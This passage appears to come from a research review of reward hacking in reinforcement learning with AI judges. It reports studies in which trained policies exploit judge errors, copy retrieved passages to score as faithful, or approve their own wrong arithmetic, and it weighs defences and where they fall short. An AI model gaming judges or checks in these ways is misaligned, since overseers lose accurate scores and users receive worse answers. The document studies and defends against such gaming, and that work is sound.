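| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge's error rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | – | 4 of 6 |

No exploitation occurred in the other 24 main runs. In the main runs, no pattern took over if it started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per update.

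A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy on normal answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, however, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the untrained policy was right 16.6% of the time. Groups there contain few accepted answers, so each accepted answer gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. This is a concern when designers add a judge specifically because the policy rarely succeeds.

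The study covers one small policy, patterns known in advance and judges of final answers. It shows which of several available exploits the policy adopts, but not how often exploits arise naturally. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more readily.

### Better scores and worse answers

Some exploits are less crude than a lone bracket. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Judges without a reference answer often score whether the documents support a response. Nagori trained policies with GRPO and GDPO on easily computed measures of word overlap that imitate such criteria, rather than on the judges' scores. The policies learned to copy passages from the documents.

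On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model, counting only answers that the policy states itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). Yet a judge that checks whether the documents support an answer would rate copied text as highly faithful. One widely used faithfulness score also returned no value for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, against 4% to 7% for the untrained model, so its average silently left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

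Copying did little harm when the policy stated its answer first, but it was damaging when the copied text replaced the answer. This suggests that designers should track answers separately from the surrounding text.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a similar failure with a faithfulness reward. Plain GRPO raised the reward to 98.9, nearly its maximum, while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the exact-match score fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Part of the problem was that GRPO gives every sentence of an answer the same credit. In one example answer, GRPO gave +0.5 each to a well-supported sentence, a copied one and an empty one, while the paper's method gave the supported sentence +1 and the other two −1. Step-level credit can therefore remove an exploit as well as create one, if the scorer detects the bad steps.

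Zhou found wrong answers that were harder to spot. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it accepted were short, tidy solutions with incorrect arithmetic.

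When the same model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. The gap can't exceed the share of problems the policy gets wrong, so a strong policy leaves less room for this exploit. Training also doesn't always produce the exploit. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both the policy and the judge, approval became inflated in three of five runs.

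### Defences and their gaps

The most direct defence is to include a verified outcome in the reward. When Zhou rewarded the policy for matching the known answer instead of for winning the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. In RLAnything, with the default weight on the votes, a step from a failed attempt cannot score higher than one from a successful attempt, however many votes approve it.

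But that protection disappears in groups where every attempt fails, because only the votes count. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard tasks, where such groups are most common. PAPO avoids this by comparing the judge's scores only among correct answers, but then a group with no correct answers provides no signal. Getting a signal from those groups is one of the main reasons to use a step judge.

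Format checks take little compute and can't be swayed by persuasive text, but they stop only the exploits their designer anticipated. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken over a run, another replaced it, and in the two runs where they did this, the first exploit came only 10 and 20 updates later. A check can also make exploitation worse. In Nagori's controlled comparison, adding a format penalty raised the rate of verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when the pipeline only cleaned the text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, penalising copying directly reduced it, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of questions.

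Updating the judge should help when the policy finds new errors to exploit, since a frozen reward model failed badly in COOPER. But RLAnything's judge learns only from steps on which its votes disagree, so the update can correct an error that appears in some of the votes but not one that appears in all of them. Suppose every attempt fails, and a useless step in one of them gets three approving votes while the steps it is compared with get only rejections. The policy then learns to repeat the useless step, and the judge gets no correction.

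A second judge can audit the first, but it may share the same weaknesses. Zhou gave the trained policy's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 77% of them, and a panel of three models from different developers, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%. When the panel was used as the training reward, the share of the policy's wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

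Judges also tend to mistakenly reject the same right answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), most of the other judges rejected 61% to 88% of the right answers that any one judge had rejected, but only 16% to 36% of those it had accepted. Making a judge stricter cut one trained model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%, but the model also refused to answer more often.

An audit works better if it doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examines two trained versions of a code-writing model, one rewarded by running tests and the other by a strong AI judge. Both wrote many programs that weren't valid code, yet their judge-based scores stayed high. A syntax check would have exposed this. For the three exploits in mathematics, the average number of steps and the accuracy on held-out problems were equally clear warning signs.

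A judge can also become more independent of the work it assesses. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of the exploiting policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. When this version provided the training reward, the judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the audit.

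Having the judge write its own answer before reading the policy's requires a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. The method also requires answers that a program can compare for a match. A judge of agents' steps could choose its own command before reading the agent's, but several commands are often equally good, so a mismatch wouldn't show that the agent had chosen badly.
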